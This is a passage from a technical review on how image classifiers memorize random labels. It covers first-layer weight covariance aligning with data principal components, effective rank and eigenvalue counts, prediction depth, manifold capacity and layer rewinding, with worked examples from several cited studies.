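For a convolutional layer, the patches must also be independent of each other and not overlap. Under these assumptions, the average first-layer weight vector is zero after any number of training steps, and the weight covariance is aligned with the data covariance. This holds for any number of classes, any learning rate and any design of the later layers.

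The proposition describes how weights are distributed across many possible training runs. A single network of ordinary size gives only an estimate of that distribution, although the same argument applies to a single run of an infinitely wide network.

### Why symmetry leads to alignment

The proof uses symmetry, and two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Suppose each input has two independent values, *x*<sub>1</sub> with variance 4 and *x*<sub>2</sub> with variance 1. The data covariance is then

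$$\Sigma_x=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes.

In a hypothetical second training run, the sign of *x*<sub>2</sub> is flipped in every example, and so is the sign of every first-layer unit's initial second weight. The flipped dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because a Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric and the labels are unrelated to the inputs. The flipped starting weights are also as probable as the original ones, because the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

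Each unit computes *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, plus a constant. Since (−*w*<sub>2</sub>)(−*x*<sub>2</sub>) = *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, every unit has the same output in both runs. The loss is therefore the same, and the first training step in the flipped run mirrors the first step in the original. The same is true of every later step, so the runs remain mirror images until training ends.

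It follows that a trained weight vector (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>) is exactly as probable as (*w*<sub>1</sub>, −*w*<sub>2</sub>), which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w_1w_2]=\mathbb{E}[w_1(-w_2)]=-\mathbb{E}[w_1w_2]$$

The off-diagonal entry of the weight covariance equals its own negative, so it must be zero. The weight covariance is therefore diagonal, like the data covariance, and the two are aligned. The same argument, with both signs flipped at once, shows that the average weight vector is zero. It does not determine the diagonal entries of the weight covariance, which could be 3 and 1, or 1 and 3.

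The full proof extends the argument from the sign flip to every rotation or reflection that leaves the data covariance unchanged. For example, if the data vary equally in several directions, rotations among those directions imply that the weights must vary equally in them too.

True labels can break the symmetry. Suppose the correct label depends on whether *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> is positive. Flipping the sign of *x*<sub>2</sub> while keeping the labels would make many labels wrong, so the flipped dataset would be less probable than the original. Training would tend to give a unit's two weights the same sign, which would make the off-diagonal entry positive.

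The proof covers gradient descent with momentum and with the usual form of weight decay, but not a penalty on the weights' absolute values, which depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Maennel and colleagues also list Adam and AdaGrad, two popular optimizers, among those the proof covers. This appears to be a mistake, because in their standard form both scale the step for each coordinate separately, which makes them depend on the axes. With these optimizers, the sign-flip argument would still work in the two-dimensional example, where the principal components are the coordinate axes, but it would fail for image patches, whose principal components generally combine many pixels.

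### Measuring misalignment

Real images are not Gaussian, so alignment in image classifiers can only be approximate. The angles between eigenvectors are a poor measure of it, because a small sampling error can rotate eigenvectors a long way when their eigenvalues are nearly equal. Maennel and colleagues trained two groups of 30 residual networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels and compared the eigenvectors of the two weight covariances. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the leading eigenvectors agreed at 0.974, but the eleventh agreed at only 0.598, even though both groups had the same training.

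Their misalignment score instead measures how far the weight covariance is from the nearest aligned matrix. The distance is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily samples can tell two probability distributions apart. When the eigenvalues of the data covariance are all different, the score is

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\sqrt{(v_i^{T}\Sigma_w v_i)\,(v_i^{T}\Sigma_w^{-1}v_i)}-1\right)$$

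Here *d* is the number of input values and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th eigenvector of the data covariance, scaled to length 1. The score is zero if the weights are aligned with the data and positive otherwise. Rescaling all the weights by the same factor does not change the score.

For an example of misaligned weights, keep the data covariance from the two-dimensional case and suppose that

$$\Sigma_w=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_w^{-1}=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

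The data eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, so the formula uses only the diagonal entries, which are 2 in the weight covariance and 2/3 in its inverse. Each axis contributes √(2 × 2/3) − 1, or about 0.155, so the two axes total about 0.31.

If the off-diagonal entries were 0.01 instead of 1, the eigenvectors of the weight covariance would still lie at 45 degrees to the axes, so the two matrices would be equally misaligned by angle alone. But the score would fall to about 0.00003, because the weights would vary almost equally in every direction.

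Maennel and colleagues applied the misalignment score to a small convolutional network with 256 first-layer filters, trained on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs. With random labels, the misalignment between filters and image patches stayed very small throughout training. The score was much larger when they replaced the data eigenvectors with a random set of perpendicular directions for comparison.

This comparison is necessary because the untrained weights already count as aligned. When weights favour no direction, their covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix. Every vector is an eigenvector of that matrix, so the weight covariance is aligned with any data covariance. Training then makes the weights vary more in some directions than in others, and the finding is that these directions are the principal components of the data.

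### From data eigenvalues to weight eigenvalues

What training adds is a relationship between two sets of eigenvalues. Let *σ<sub>i</sub>* be the standard deviation of the data along the *i*th principal component, and let *τ<sub>i</sub>* be the standard deviation of the weights along it. Maennel and colleagues define a function *f* that maps one to the other:

$$f(\sigma_i)=\tau_i=\sqrt{v_i^{T}\Sigma_w v_i}$$

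In the two-dimensional example, the data have standard deviations of 2 and 1. If training leaves the weights with variances of 3 and 1 along the same axes, then *f*(2) = √3 (about 1.73) and *f*(1) = 1. Before training, *f* is flat. Given the data covariance, *f* determines the whole weight covariance.

In fully connected networks trained on Gaussian inputs with random labels, *f* rose and then fell as *σ* increased, although in some networks it only rose or only fell. It did both in a network with 30 input dimensions and 2,048 first-layer units, only rose in one with 256 first-layer units and fewer training examples, and only fell in one with ten input dimensions.

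Maennel and colleagues explain the shape informally. Gradient descent moves the weights faster along directions in which the inputs vary more, so *τ* initially rises with *σ*. But the variance of the signal reaching a unit is the sum of *τ<sub>i</sub>*²*σ<sub>i</sub>*² over all components, so if *τ* kept rising, the largest component would dominate the others. They suggest that training compensates by giving the largest components less weight.

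The largest component of image patches is dominant. For 5×5 patches from CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue is 12.3 and the next is 1.45, so even with a flat *f*, the largest component would contribute more than eight times as much variance as the next.

The curve for natural images also rises and then falls, but less smoothly. To find out why, Maennel and colleagues started from Gaussian data and made it more like real images one step at a time. Replacing Gaussian patches with real ones barely changed the curve, as long as neighbouring patches came from different images. The curve changed noticeably when they restored the original images, in which neighbouring patches are correlated, and it changed more when the patches overlapped. The departure from the smooth curve comes mostly from relationships between patches, which the proposition assumes do not exist.

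They left open whether a formula could describe *f*. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) partly answers this for a closely related quantity, the first layer's sensitivity to each spatial frequency, from coarse to fine patterns in the image. This "energy profile" was nearly the same across initial weights, architectures and training sets, and very different from that of untrained filters. A formula derived for convolutional networks without nonlinear functions fitted the profiles of real networks very well, whether the labels were true or random.

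### Does training on random labels help with a new task?

If the first layer learns statistics of the images and not just the labels, it should be useful for a new task. Maennel and colleagues tested this by training networks on images with random labels and then fine-tuning them (continuing the training) on different images from the same dataset, with either true labels or new random ones. In one experiment, VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 others. It learned the new labels faster than a network that started from random weights, whether the new labels were true or random.

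VGG16 still learned faster after training on random labels when Maennel and colleagues scaled each layer back to its original overall size before fine-tuning. They did this to rule out a simpler explanation, that the first round of training enlarged the weights, which can speed up later training by changing the effective learning rate. They report the same result for an 18-layer residual network in their introduction, but according to their appendix they never rescaled that network, because they saw no obvious way to do so without changing its predictions.

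This weakens some of the evidence from the wider search, which covered about 3,000 trained networks with varied settings. Training on random labels often sped up later training. But in one of the two sets of ImageNet experiments, only the residual networks benefited, and larger weights could explain that.

Maennel and colleagues tested more directly whether the weight covariance causes the benefit. They trained a small network with one convolutional layer on random labels and computed the covariance of its filters. They then built a new network and drew its filters from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new network learned as quickly as one that received the trained filters, within measurement error. The sampled filters had never been fitted to any labels, so the benefit in this network came from the filters' statistics, not from memorized labels.

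Maennel and colleagues then removed the random-label training. For a network with three convolutional layers, they computed the 16 leading principal components of the image patches and used them, suitably scaled, as the first layer's filters. They passed the images through this layer, computed the principal components of its output to obtain the second layer's filters, and repeated the procedure for the third. The table compares accuracy on true labels after 1,000 training steps using these filters and using filters taken from a network trained on random labels.

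| Convolutional layers replaced | Filters computed from images: training | Filters computed from images: test | Filters trained on random labels: training | Filters trained on random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 53% | 58% | 53% |
| First | 61% | 55% | 70% | 51% |
| First two | 67% | 56% | 75% | 53% |
| All three | 68% | 56% | 78% | 57% |

After 100 steps, the computed and trained filters performed almost equally, and replacing all three layers with either set raised training accuracy from 31% to 41%. After 1,000 steps, the computed filters still matched the trained ones in test accuracy but were ten points behind in training accuracy. The principal components therefore account for the early gain but not for everything the network kept from training on random labels.

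The precise shape of *f* made little difference in these experiments. Giving all 16 components equal weight worked about as well as a curve that rises and falls. The choice of components mattered much more. Using the 16 *smallest* components in all three layers gave a test accuracy of 44% after 1,000 steps, compared with 53% when training started from random weights.

### When training on random labels slows learning

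In another experiment with VGG16, training on random labels slowed later learning. Maennel and colleagues attribute this to units in the later layers that stop responding. If a unit's weighted sum is negative for every image, its output stays at zero, and so does the gradient that would change its incoming weights. The unit can then recover only if changes in earlier layers alter its input.

As the network trained on random labels, units in its later layers responded to fewer and fewer images. When the network switched to a new task, activity in those layers dropped abruptly and did not recover. This left fewer working units for the new task, which could cancel out the benefit from the early layers. These results fit other evidence that memorization affects late layers most.

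The slower VGG16 network had 50 random classes instead of five, larger initial weights and a shorter first round of training than the faster one, so the comparison does not show which of these differences made the units inactive. A test with small convolutional networks gives better evidence that losing units causes the slowdown. Widening the fully connected layer from 64 to 1,024 units, which leaves more working units after some become inactive, reduced the slowdown.

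### Alignment with true labels

The convolutional network that Maennel and colleagues used to measure misalignment behaved almost the same way when trained on true labels. Its filters stayed aligned with the image patches throughout training, and *f* again rose and then fell. Proposition 1 does not cover this case, but an intuitive explanation is that a 3×3 patch contains very little information about whether an image shows a cat or a truck. Relative to such small patches, even true labels are nearly random.

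Alignment in the first convolutional layer therefore does not distinguish memorizing networks from generalizing ones. Networks also do not seem to need this alignment to generalize. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* notes that common convolutional networks perform about as well when the first layer keeps its random initial filters during training.

The result also limits what we can conclude from training on random labels, because some of what the network learns reflects the images and would be there with any labels. Identifying a change specific to memorization requires a comparison with a network trained on true labels, since a comparison with an untrained network would also include changes that reflect the images.

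### Eigenvalues that do differ

Loftus compared MNIST networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels. Both exceeded 99% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 98.3% with true labels and 9.9% with shuffled labels. Of the 512 first-layer eigenvalues, about 33 fell outside the range expected for a random matrix with true labels, and about 389 did with shuffled labels. The difference remained when the networks were compared at equal training loss.

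This is compatible with alignment in both kinds of network, because alignment concerns the directions of the eigenvectors, while Loftus counted how many eigenvalues had grown. The first layer of his networks also receives a whole handwritten digit rather than a small patch, and the whole digit contains a lot of information about its label.

Loftus explains the numbers with an informal argument. To separate ten classes, a layer needs to change strongly along only a few directions, roughly in proportion to the number of classes. Random labels have no shared structure, so each example requires its own adjustment, and the number of directions grows until it reaches the width of the layer. This agrees with the evidence from activations that memorizing networks use more directions.

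One weakness of the count is that it depends on the size of the weights. For a random matrix whose entries have variance *s*², the eigenvalues should lie between

$$s^2(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2\quad\text{and}\quad s^2(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$$

where *γ* is the ratio of the matrix's two dimensions. With *s*² = 1 and *γ* = 1/4, the range is 0.25 to 2.25. Doubling every weight would multiply the eigenvalues by four and spread them from 1 to 9. Many would then lie above 2.25, although the matrix would be just as random as before. Loftus estimated *s*² from the untrained weights, so any general growth of the weights during training would raise his count. Fitting random labels does tend to require larger weights relative to the margin.

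General growth doesn't fully explain the difference, because the shape of the eigenvalue distribution also differs. Loftus also compared the eigenvalues with the best-fitting random-matrix distribution, which allows for a change of scale. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.07 for true labels and 0.23 for shuffled labels.

The difference also appeared on CIFAR-10, but its form depended on the layer. In a convolutional network, both true and shuffled labels produced many large eigenvalues in the convolutional layers. In the deepest of these, 49% of the eigenvalues were outside the expected range with true labels and 84% with shuffled labels. The difference was clearest in the fully connected layer after the convolutional layers.

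Loftus also tried to estimate the share of human labeling mistakes from a network's weights. He calibrated a detector on CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise, then applied it to networks trained on labels from human annotators. The estimate was off by 3% for a set with about 9% wrong labels and too low by 9% for a set with about 40% wrong labels. The underestimate may have occurred because people's mistakes follow patterns, such as confusing cats with dogs, while the artificial errors were uniform.

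### Is a memorizing network's weight matrix higher in rank?

The singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pairs of directions. An input along the first direction of a pair comes out along the second, multiplied by a strength called the singular value. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses, which equals the number of nonzero singular values. Trained weight matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers use an *effective rank*, which counts weak directions less. Effective rank is high when the singular values are similar and low when a few dominate.

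Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, measured effective rank in fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Both reached zero training error. The middle layers had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels, probably because images in the same class share structure that a few directions can capture.

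They kept the learning rate constant because lowering it during training, as is usual, makes networks fit random labels only near the end, which would complicate the comparison. But they compared networks after the same number of epochs, not at the same loss, so unlike Loftus's result, theirs doesn't control for the extra time that random labels take to fit.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with VGG16 and with a speech-recognition network. The results were similar, but the speech result is weaker evidence about memorization because that network never fully fitted its random labels.

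Training on shuffled labels can raise effective rank in some layers and lower it in others, so a high effective rank is not a general sign of memorization. Loftus used a version of effective rank that runs from near 0 to 1. In the fully connected layer of his convolutional network, it was 0.69 with true labels and 0.93 with shuffled labels, which agrees with Yunis and colleagues. But in the first layer of his MNIST network, it was 0.61 with true labels and 0.47 with shuffled labels.

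The MNIST network with shuffled labels had far more large eigenvalues but a lower effective rank. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a matrix starts with ten eigenvalues of 1, which gives an effective rank of 10. If training raises one of them to 5, the effective rank falls to about 7.9. If training instead raises five of them to 20, the effective rank falls further, to about 6.1, because those five dominate the rest.

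The two studies also define their measures differently. Both compute the entropy of a set of numbers scaled to add up to 1. Loftus uses the eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values, and takes the exponential of the entropy. Yunis and colleagues use the singular values themselves and do not take the exponential. Squaring exaggerates the differences between directions, so values from the two studies are not comparable.

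### Agreement between adjacent layers

Another difference concerns how neighbouring layers fit together. The singular value decomposition gives each layer a strongest output direction and a strongest input direction. If one layer's strongest output direction matches the next layer's strongest input direction, the largest signal passes straight on. Yunis and colleagues measured this agreement as

$$A_{jj}=|\langle u_j,\,v'_j\rangle|$$

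where *u<sub>j</sub>* is the *j*th output direction of one layer and *v*′<sub>*j*</sub> is the *j*th input direction of the next, in order of strength. A value of 1 means that the directions coincide, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

Agreement developed between the middle layers with both true and random labels. It lasted throughout training with true labels but disappeared as training continued with random ones, although this difference was weaker in VGG16 and the speech network. The rise and fall of agreement with random labels fits the finding that networks learn shared patterns before they memorize noise, but Yunis and colleagues did not test whether agreement declines when memorization begins.

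Agreement is probably less useful than rank as a general sign of generalization. Yunis and colleagues trained larger networks normally to classify images, generate images, recognize speech or model language. These networks generalized even though their agreement was weak and often faded over time.

### Does low rank cause generalization?

Comparing true with random labels cannot show whether low rank helps a network generalize or is just a by-product of structured labels. Grokking avoids part of this problem because the labels stay the same. In networks trained on modular addition, Yunis and colleagues found that effective rank dropped at the same time as the loss on held-out examples. They found a similar drop in a 12-layer network trained on MNIST.

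Weight decay could have caused both the generalization and the drop in rank. When the network was trained on 30% of the addition examples without weight decay, it neither generalized nor became low in rank during the experiment. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared singular values, so a network can lower the penalty by shrinking the directions that contribute least to its accuracy. In larger networks, Yunis and colleagues found that stronger weight decay led to lower effective rank.

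Neither generalization nor a fall in effective rank requires weight decay, though, since both occurred without it in a network trained on 90% of the examples. This network had a much larger overall weight norm than the one that generalized through grokking, which is further evidence that rank is more informative than weight size. Still, Yunis and colleagues caution that high-rank networks might also generalize. Yunis adds that the rank a network needs probably depends on its task, since a language model may have to memorize rare words while a ten-class image classifier does not.

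### Random labels compared with random features

In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) found that training on random labels can give a network worse features than those of a layer with random, untrained weights, although the transfer experiments might suggest that it generally improves them. They studied networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and compared the hidden layer's activations, known as its representation, after training on true labels, after training on random labels and without training.

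Their measure, *information imbalance*, tests whether images that are close together in one representation are also close in another. For each image, it finds the nearest neighbour in representation *A* and looks up that neighbour's rank by distance in representation *B*. With *N* images,

$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\times(\text{average rank in }B\text{ of the nearest neighbour in }A)$$

Ranks start at zero. If the nearest neighbours in *A* have an average rank of 50 among 1,000 images in *B*, the imbalance is 0.1. The imbalance is near 0 when *A* predicts the neighbours in *B* well and near 1 when it does not predict them at all. It can differ in the two directions. If *A* predicts *B* better than *B* predicts *A*, *A* counts as more informative.

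Umar and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 4,000 to 40,000 and increased the number of weights along with it. The representation trained on true labels and the untrained one remained equally informative and became more alike as the networks grew. The representation trained on random labels became less informative than the untrained one, but only when the network had about 20 or 30 weights per training example and the dataset was large. With about five weights per example, these two representations were equally informative.

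Umar and colleagues also trained a classifier on true labels using each representation. The untrained representation consistently gave better test accuracy than the one trained on random labels, although the gap narrowed in networks with more weights per example. They conclude that the hidden layer encodes information about the random labels, and that this biases the layer even in large networks.

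This is compatible with the faster learning that Maennel and colleagues observed. They kept training the whole network and measured mainly how quickly its accuracy rose, whereas Umar and colleagues measured how useful the representation was without further training. A network's starting weights can speed up learning even if its initial representation is worse, because later training can correct the representation.

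The function *f* suggests one way this could happen. Suppose training on random labels enlarges the weights along one direction of the data and leaves them small along another. Gradient descent can then make quick use of the first direction. But distances between images in the hidden layer also depend mostly on that direction, so differences along the second barely affect which images are neighbours. If the true classes differ along the second direction, they will be harder to separate for a classifier that cannot change the representation. Fine-tuning can enlarge the weights along the second direction again. Neither study tested this explanation.

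The results also agree more closely on final accuracy than on speed. In their first pair of experiments with VGG16, Maennel and colleagues found lower final test accuracy on true labels after training on random ones, even in the network that learned faster. Accuracy did improve slightly in a few of their other settings. The two groups also used different kinds of network. A convolutional filter processes only small patches of an image, whose statistics are useful for almost any image task, while each hidden unit in the networks of Umar and colleagues receives the whole image and can adapt to the labels of particular examples.

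## What evidence places memorization in the last layers?

When Maennel and colleagues trained networks on random labels, units in the later layers stopped responding. Other researchers have looked for the memorized labels by checking whether each layer's activations already reveal the label the network will output. In image classifiers, true labels usually become readable gradually across the layers, while random or wrong labels become readable only near the output.

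### Reading labels from each layer

A *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by a vote among the *k* training images with the most similar activations. *DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018) used *k* = 30, so an image's own label contributes at most one vote in 30. The vote can therefore reproduce a random label only if the layer has moved the image close to others that share that label.

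Cohen and colleagues trained a wide residual network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with either true or random labels. They fitted a nearest-neighbour classifier and two linear classifiers to the activations of each layer. With true labels, these classifiers became gradually more accurate from layer to layer, whereas with random labels they could reproduce the training labels only in the last layers.

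They also compared the nearest-neighbour vote near the output with the network's own predictions. With random labels, the difference between the two changed in the same way on training and test images until the network had fitted all its training labels. It then approached zero on the training images but grew on the test images. In memorizing the training labels, the network had grouped the training images by label but had not grouped new images this way.

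*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* reports a particularly sharp boundary between feature learning and memorization in networks trained on random labels with data augmentation. These networks consist of an encoder, which learns useful features, and a few final layers called a projector. Nearest-neighbour classifiers could reproduce the random labels only from the projector, where they could no longer predict the true labels.

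### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, adapted this approach to measure single images. They took a nearest-neighbour vote at the input and after successive layers, again with *k* = 30. The *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer.

Suppose the network classifies an image as a ship, and the votes from the input onwards are "plane", "ship", "plane", "ship", "ship". Counting the input as layer 0, the prediction depth is 3. The vote for "ship" at layer 1 doesn't count, because the vote at layer 2 is "plane".

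Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in two kinds of convolutional network and one fully connected network, on four image datasets. Typical images of a class had low depths, some of them zero. The images with the greatest depths were mislabelled or visually confusing.

They trained 250 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, each time holding out a different random tenth of the data, so they could compare the same image in networks that had trained on it and networks that had not. A mislabelled image typically had a low depth when held out, because the networks quickly assigned it to the class it resembled. When it was in the training set, its depth was high. The image's appearance can't explain this difference, since the image is the same.

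High depth is not specific to memorization, though. Some unclear photographs and images of rare subgroups had high depths whether or not the network had trained on them.

Baldock and colleagues also trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 after randomizing 40% of the labels. In the earlier layers, the votes tended to place the mislabelled training images in their correct classes. In later layers, the votes changed to the assigned labels. The network's predictions for these images also changed from the correct classes to the assigned labels during training.

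Mislabelled examples may have high prediction depths partly because the network fits them with small margins. Across test images, prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the output margin. To test the connection, Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to distinguish horses from deer, using a loss that does not reward confidence and small, noise-free training steps. The average output margin was 0.0002, compared with 16 under standard training, and the network separated the classes only in its last layers. The labels were correct, so late separation can occur without label noise.

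### Differences between whole networks

Comparisons between memorizing and generalizing networks also find the largest differences in the later layers. For *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and five with one shared set of random labels. Both groups reached nearly zero training loss.

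Units in separately trained networks do not correspond one to one. Canonical correlation analysis gets around this by finding weighted combinations of units in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other. The distance between two layers is then

$$d=1-\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i$$

where *ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the correlation for the *i*th pair of combinations and *α<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the layer's activity that it accounts for. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 1 − (0.72 + 0.06) = 0.22.

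In the early layers, memorizing networks were as similar to each other as generalizing networks were. In the later layers, the generalizing networks were much more alike than the memorizing ones, which differed from each other as much as they differed from the generalizing networks. At the output, the networks in each group agreed closely on the training images, but only the generalizing networks also agreed on test images, consistent with the later results of Attri and Guth.

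In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured the *intrinsic dimension* of a layer's activations, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe them. It can be much smaller than the number of units. For instance, activations that lie along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many units the layer has.

Their estimate uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Let *μ<sub>i</sub>* be the second distance divided by the first. If the points have an intrinsic dimension of *d* and are evenly spread at this small scale, the ratio has the probability density *dμ*<sup>−(*d*+1)</sup>. The most likely value of *d* given *N* points is

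$$d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}$$

so an average logarithm of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10. In high dimensions, the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first.

In 14 networks trained on ImageNet with true labels, the dimension generally rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the last hidden layer, which had 512 to 4,096 units depending on the network, it ranged from about 12 to 25. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer tended to have a lower test error, with a correlation of 0.94.

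Ansuini and colleagues compared true and shuffled labels only in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. With true labels, the dimension fell steadily from input to output. With shuffled labels, it grew considerably in the second half of the network and came close to the maximum possible in the output layer.

This is weaker evidence than the nearest-neighbour results, because it comes from a single small network and the dimension estimates are unreliable. Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) proves that common estimators do not track the true dimension of a layer's activations. The later layers of the two MNIST networks may still differ, but the difference may not be in dimension.

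A rise in the final layer's estimated dimension during training is not a reliable sign of memorization either. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes earlier work by Ma and colleagues in which this dimension fell and then rose as the network overfitted noisy labels. But Ansuini and colleagues saw a similar fall and slow rise in VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, without substantial overfitting.

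### Correct and assigned labels in the same network

The most detailed case for the last layers comes from Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They randomized some of the training labels and then followed both the assigned and the correct labels through the network, using four groups of images:

- *Unpermuted* examples are training images that kept their correct labels.
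- *Permuted* examples are training images that received random labels, and the analysis groups them by those labels.
- *Restored* examples are the same images as the permuted ones, but the analysis groups them by their correct labels, which the network never received.
- *Test* examples are new images with correct labels.

A few permuted labels are correct by chance. Stephenson and colleagues kept these so that the permuted labels would carry no information about the images.

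At each layer, the experiment used 50 images from each of 100 classes. The activations for one class form a cloud of points, called a manifold. *Manifold capacity* measures how easily a layer separates these clouds. Suppose each class is randomly assigned to one of two sides. With enough dimensions, a flat boundary can put every cloud on its assigned side. The capacity is the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions needed to make this possible for about half of all assignments.

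By a standard result, a flat boundary in *N* dimensions can typically separate up to about 2*N* unrelated points, which sets the range of the capacity. If each cloud shrank to a single point, 50 dimensions would be enough for 100 classes, and the capacity would be 2. If the images in each class had nothing in common, the boundary would have to separate 5,000 unrelated points, which would take about 2,500 dimensions, and the capacity would be 0.04.

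Two other measurements help explain the capacity. The *manifold radius* is the size of a cloud, and the *manifold dimension* is roughly the number of directions in which it extends. Both depend only on the parts of the cloud that affect where the boundary can go. Smaller clouds that extend in fewer directions are easier to separate.

The main results are for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels permuted. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, capacity rose with depth for both restored and test examples, so the network was separating mislabelled images by their correct classes even though it was training on the wrong labels. The capacity for permuted examples stayed near its minimum in every layer.

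By the end of training, the network had fitted the wrong labels. The capacity for permuted examples was still near its minimum through most of the network, then rose abruptly in the last few layers as the radius and dimension of those examples fell. In the same layers, the capacity for restored examples dropped below its earlier level. The early layers had changed little and still grouped mislabelled images by their correct classes.

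Ansuini and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises in the late layers of a memorizing network, while Stephenson and colleagues found that manifold dimension falls. These results do not necessarily conflict, because intrinsic dimension describes all the images together, whereas manifold dimension describes one class at a time as it affects the boundary between classes. A network could shrink each cloud of images that share a label while spreading the whole collection over more directions.

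ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, showed a similar change in its last two layers on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although it had not fully memorized Tiny ImageNet. The change was weaker in AlexNet. In a fully connected network trained on artificial data, the permuted labels became easier to separate as early as the second of five hidden layers. The abrupt change near the output may therefore depend on the architecture or the data.

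### Rewinding a layer

If the last layers are responsible for memorization, undoing their late training should undo the effects of memorization. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced a way to test this in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*. They reset one layer's weights to their starting values, or to values saved earlier in training, left the other layers unchanged, and measured test error without further training. They called a layer *critical* if resetting it ruined the network's performance and *ambient* if resetting it made little difference.

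In a fully connected network trained on MNIST with true labels, only the first layer was critical, meaning that resetting it to its starting weights after training greatly reduced accuracy. Giving any layer *new* random weights reduced accuracy to chance. An ambient layer, which can be reset to its starting weights with little effect, is therefore still needed, since the trained layers around it depend on those particular weights.

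VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 also had sensitive early layers and robust late ones. In residual networks, the critical layers were spread throughout the network. Resetting several layers together usually hurt performance, even when resetting each one alone did not. These experiments used true labels, so they show that a network can generalize without the later part of some layers' training, but they don't show where a network memorizes.

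Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16 for 1,000 epochs with partly randomized labels, then rewound only the last convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier epoch. The three fully connected layers after it kept their final weights. The resulting network reached more than 90% of the best test accuracy achieved with early stopping, which means ending training when test accuracy peaks.

Stephenson and colleagues do not state the noise level for this test. It was probably 50%, as in their other main experiments with VGG-16. The 10% they mention elsewhere is for a separate experiment on network width.

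Rewinding the last layer of AlexNet also reversed a significant part of the decline in test accuracy, and in ResNet-18 the effect appeared in the final two layers. Rewinding an early layer of VGG-16 did not help, and test accuracy was lower the earlier in training the weights came from. The early layers' weights took longer to settle than the late layers' weights, even though the early layers' activations changed little during memorization.

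### Why networks ignore wrong labels at first

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why networks learn so little from random labels at the start of training. Let *N<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) be the network's score for class *c* on image *x*. The network converts these scores into probabilities:

$$P_M(c|x)=\frac{e^{N_c(x)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_k e^{N_k(x)}$$

Let *P<sub>L</sub>*(*c*|*x*) be 1 for the training label and 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log *P<sub>M</sub>* for the training labels. Since log *P<sub>M</sub>* = *N<sub>c</sub>* − log *Z*, it splits into two parts:

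$$\mathcal{L}=-\Big\langle\sum_c P_L(c|x)\,N_c(x)\Big\rangle+\big\langle\log Z(x)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets are averages over the training set. Only the first part depends on the labels.

The effect is easiest to see in the last layer. Let *w<sub>cβ</sub>* be the weight from unit *β* to the score for class *c*, let *φ<sub>β</sub>*(*x*) be the unit's activation, and let *φ̄<sub>β</sub>* be its average over all training images. Stephenson and colleagues write the gradient as

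$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{c\beta}}=-\big\langle P_L(c|x)\,(\phi_\beta(x)-\bar\phi_\beta)\big\rangle+\big\langle P_M(c|x)\,(\phi_\beta(x)-\bar\phi_\beta)\big\rangle$$

With small starting weights, the network gives all classes nearly the same probability. *P<sub>M</sub>* is then almost constant, and the label-independent term nearly vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero.

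The label-dependent term sums the unit's deviations over the images labelled *c*. If those labels are correct, the images may share a feature that makes the unit respond more strongly than usual, giving a large sum. If the labels are random, the images are a random sample, so positive and negative deviations mostly cancel.

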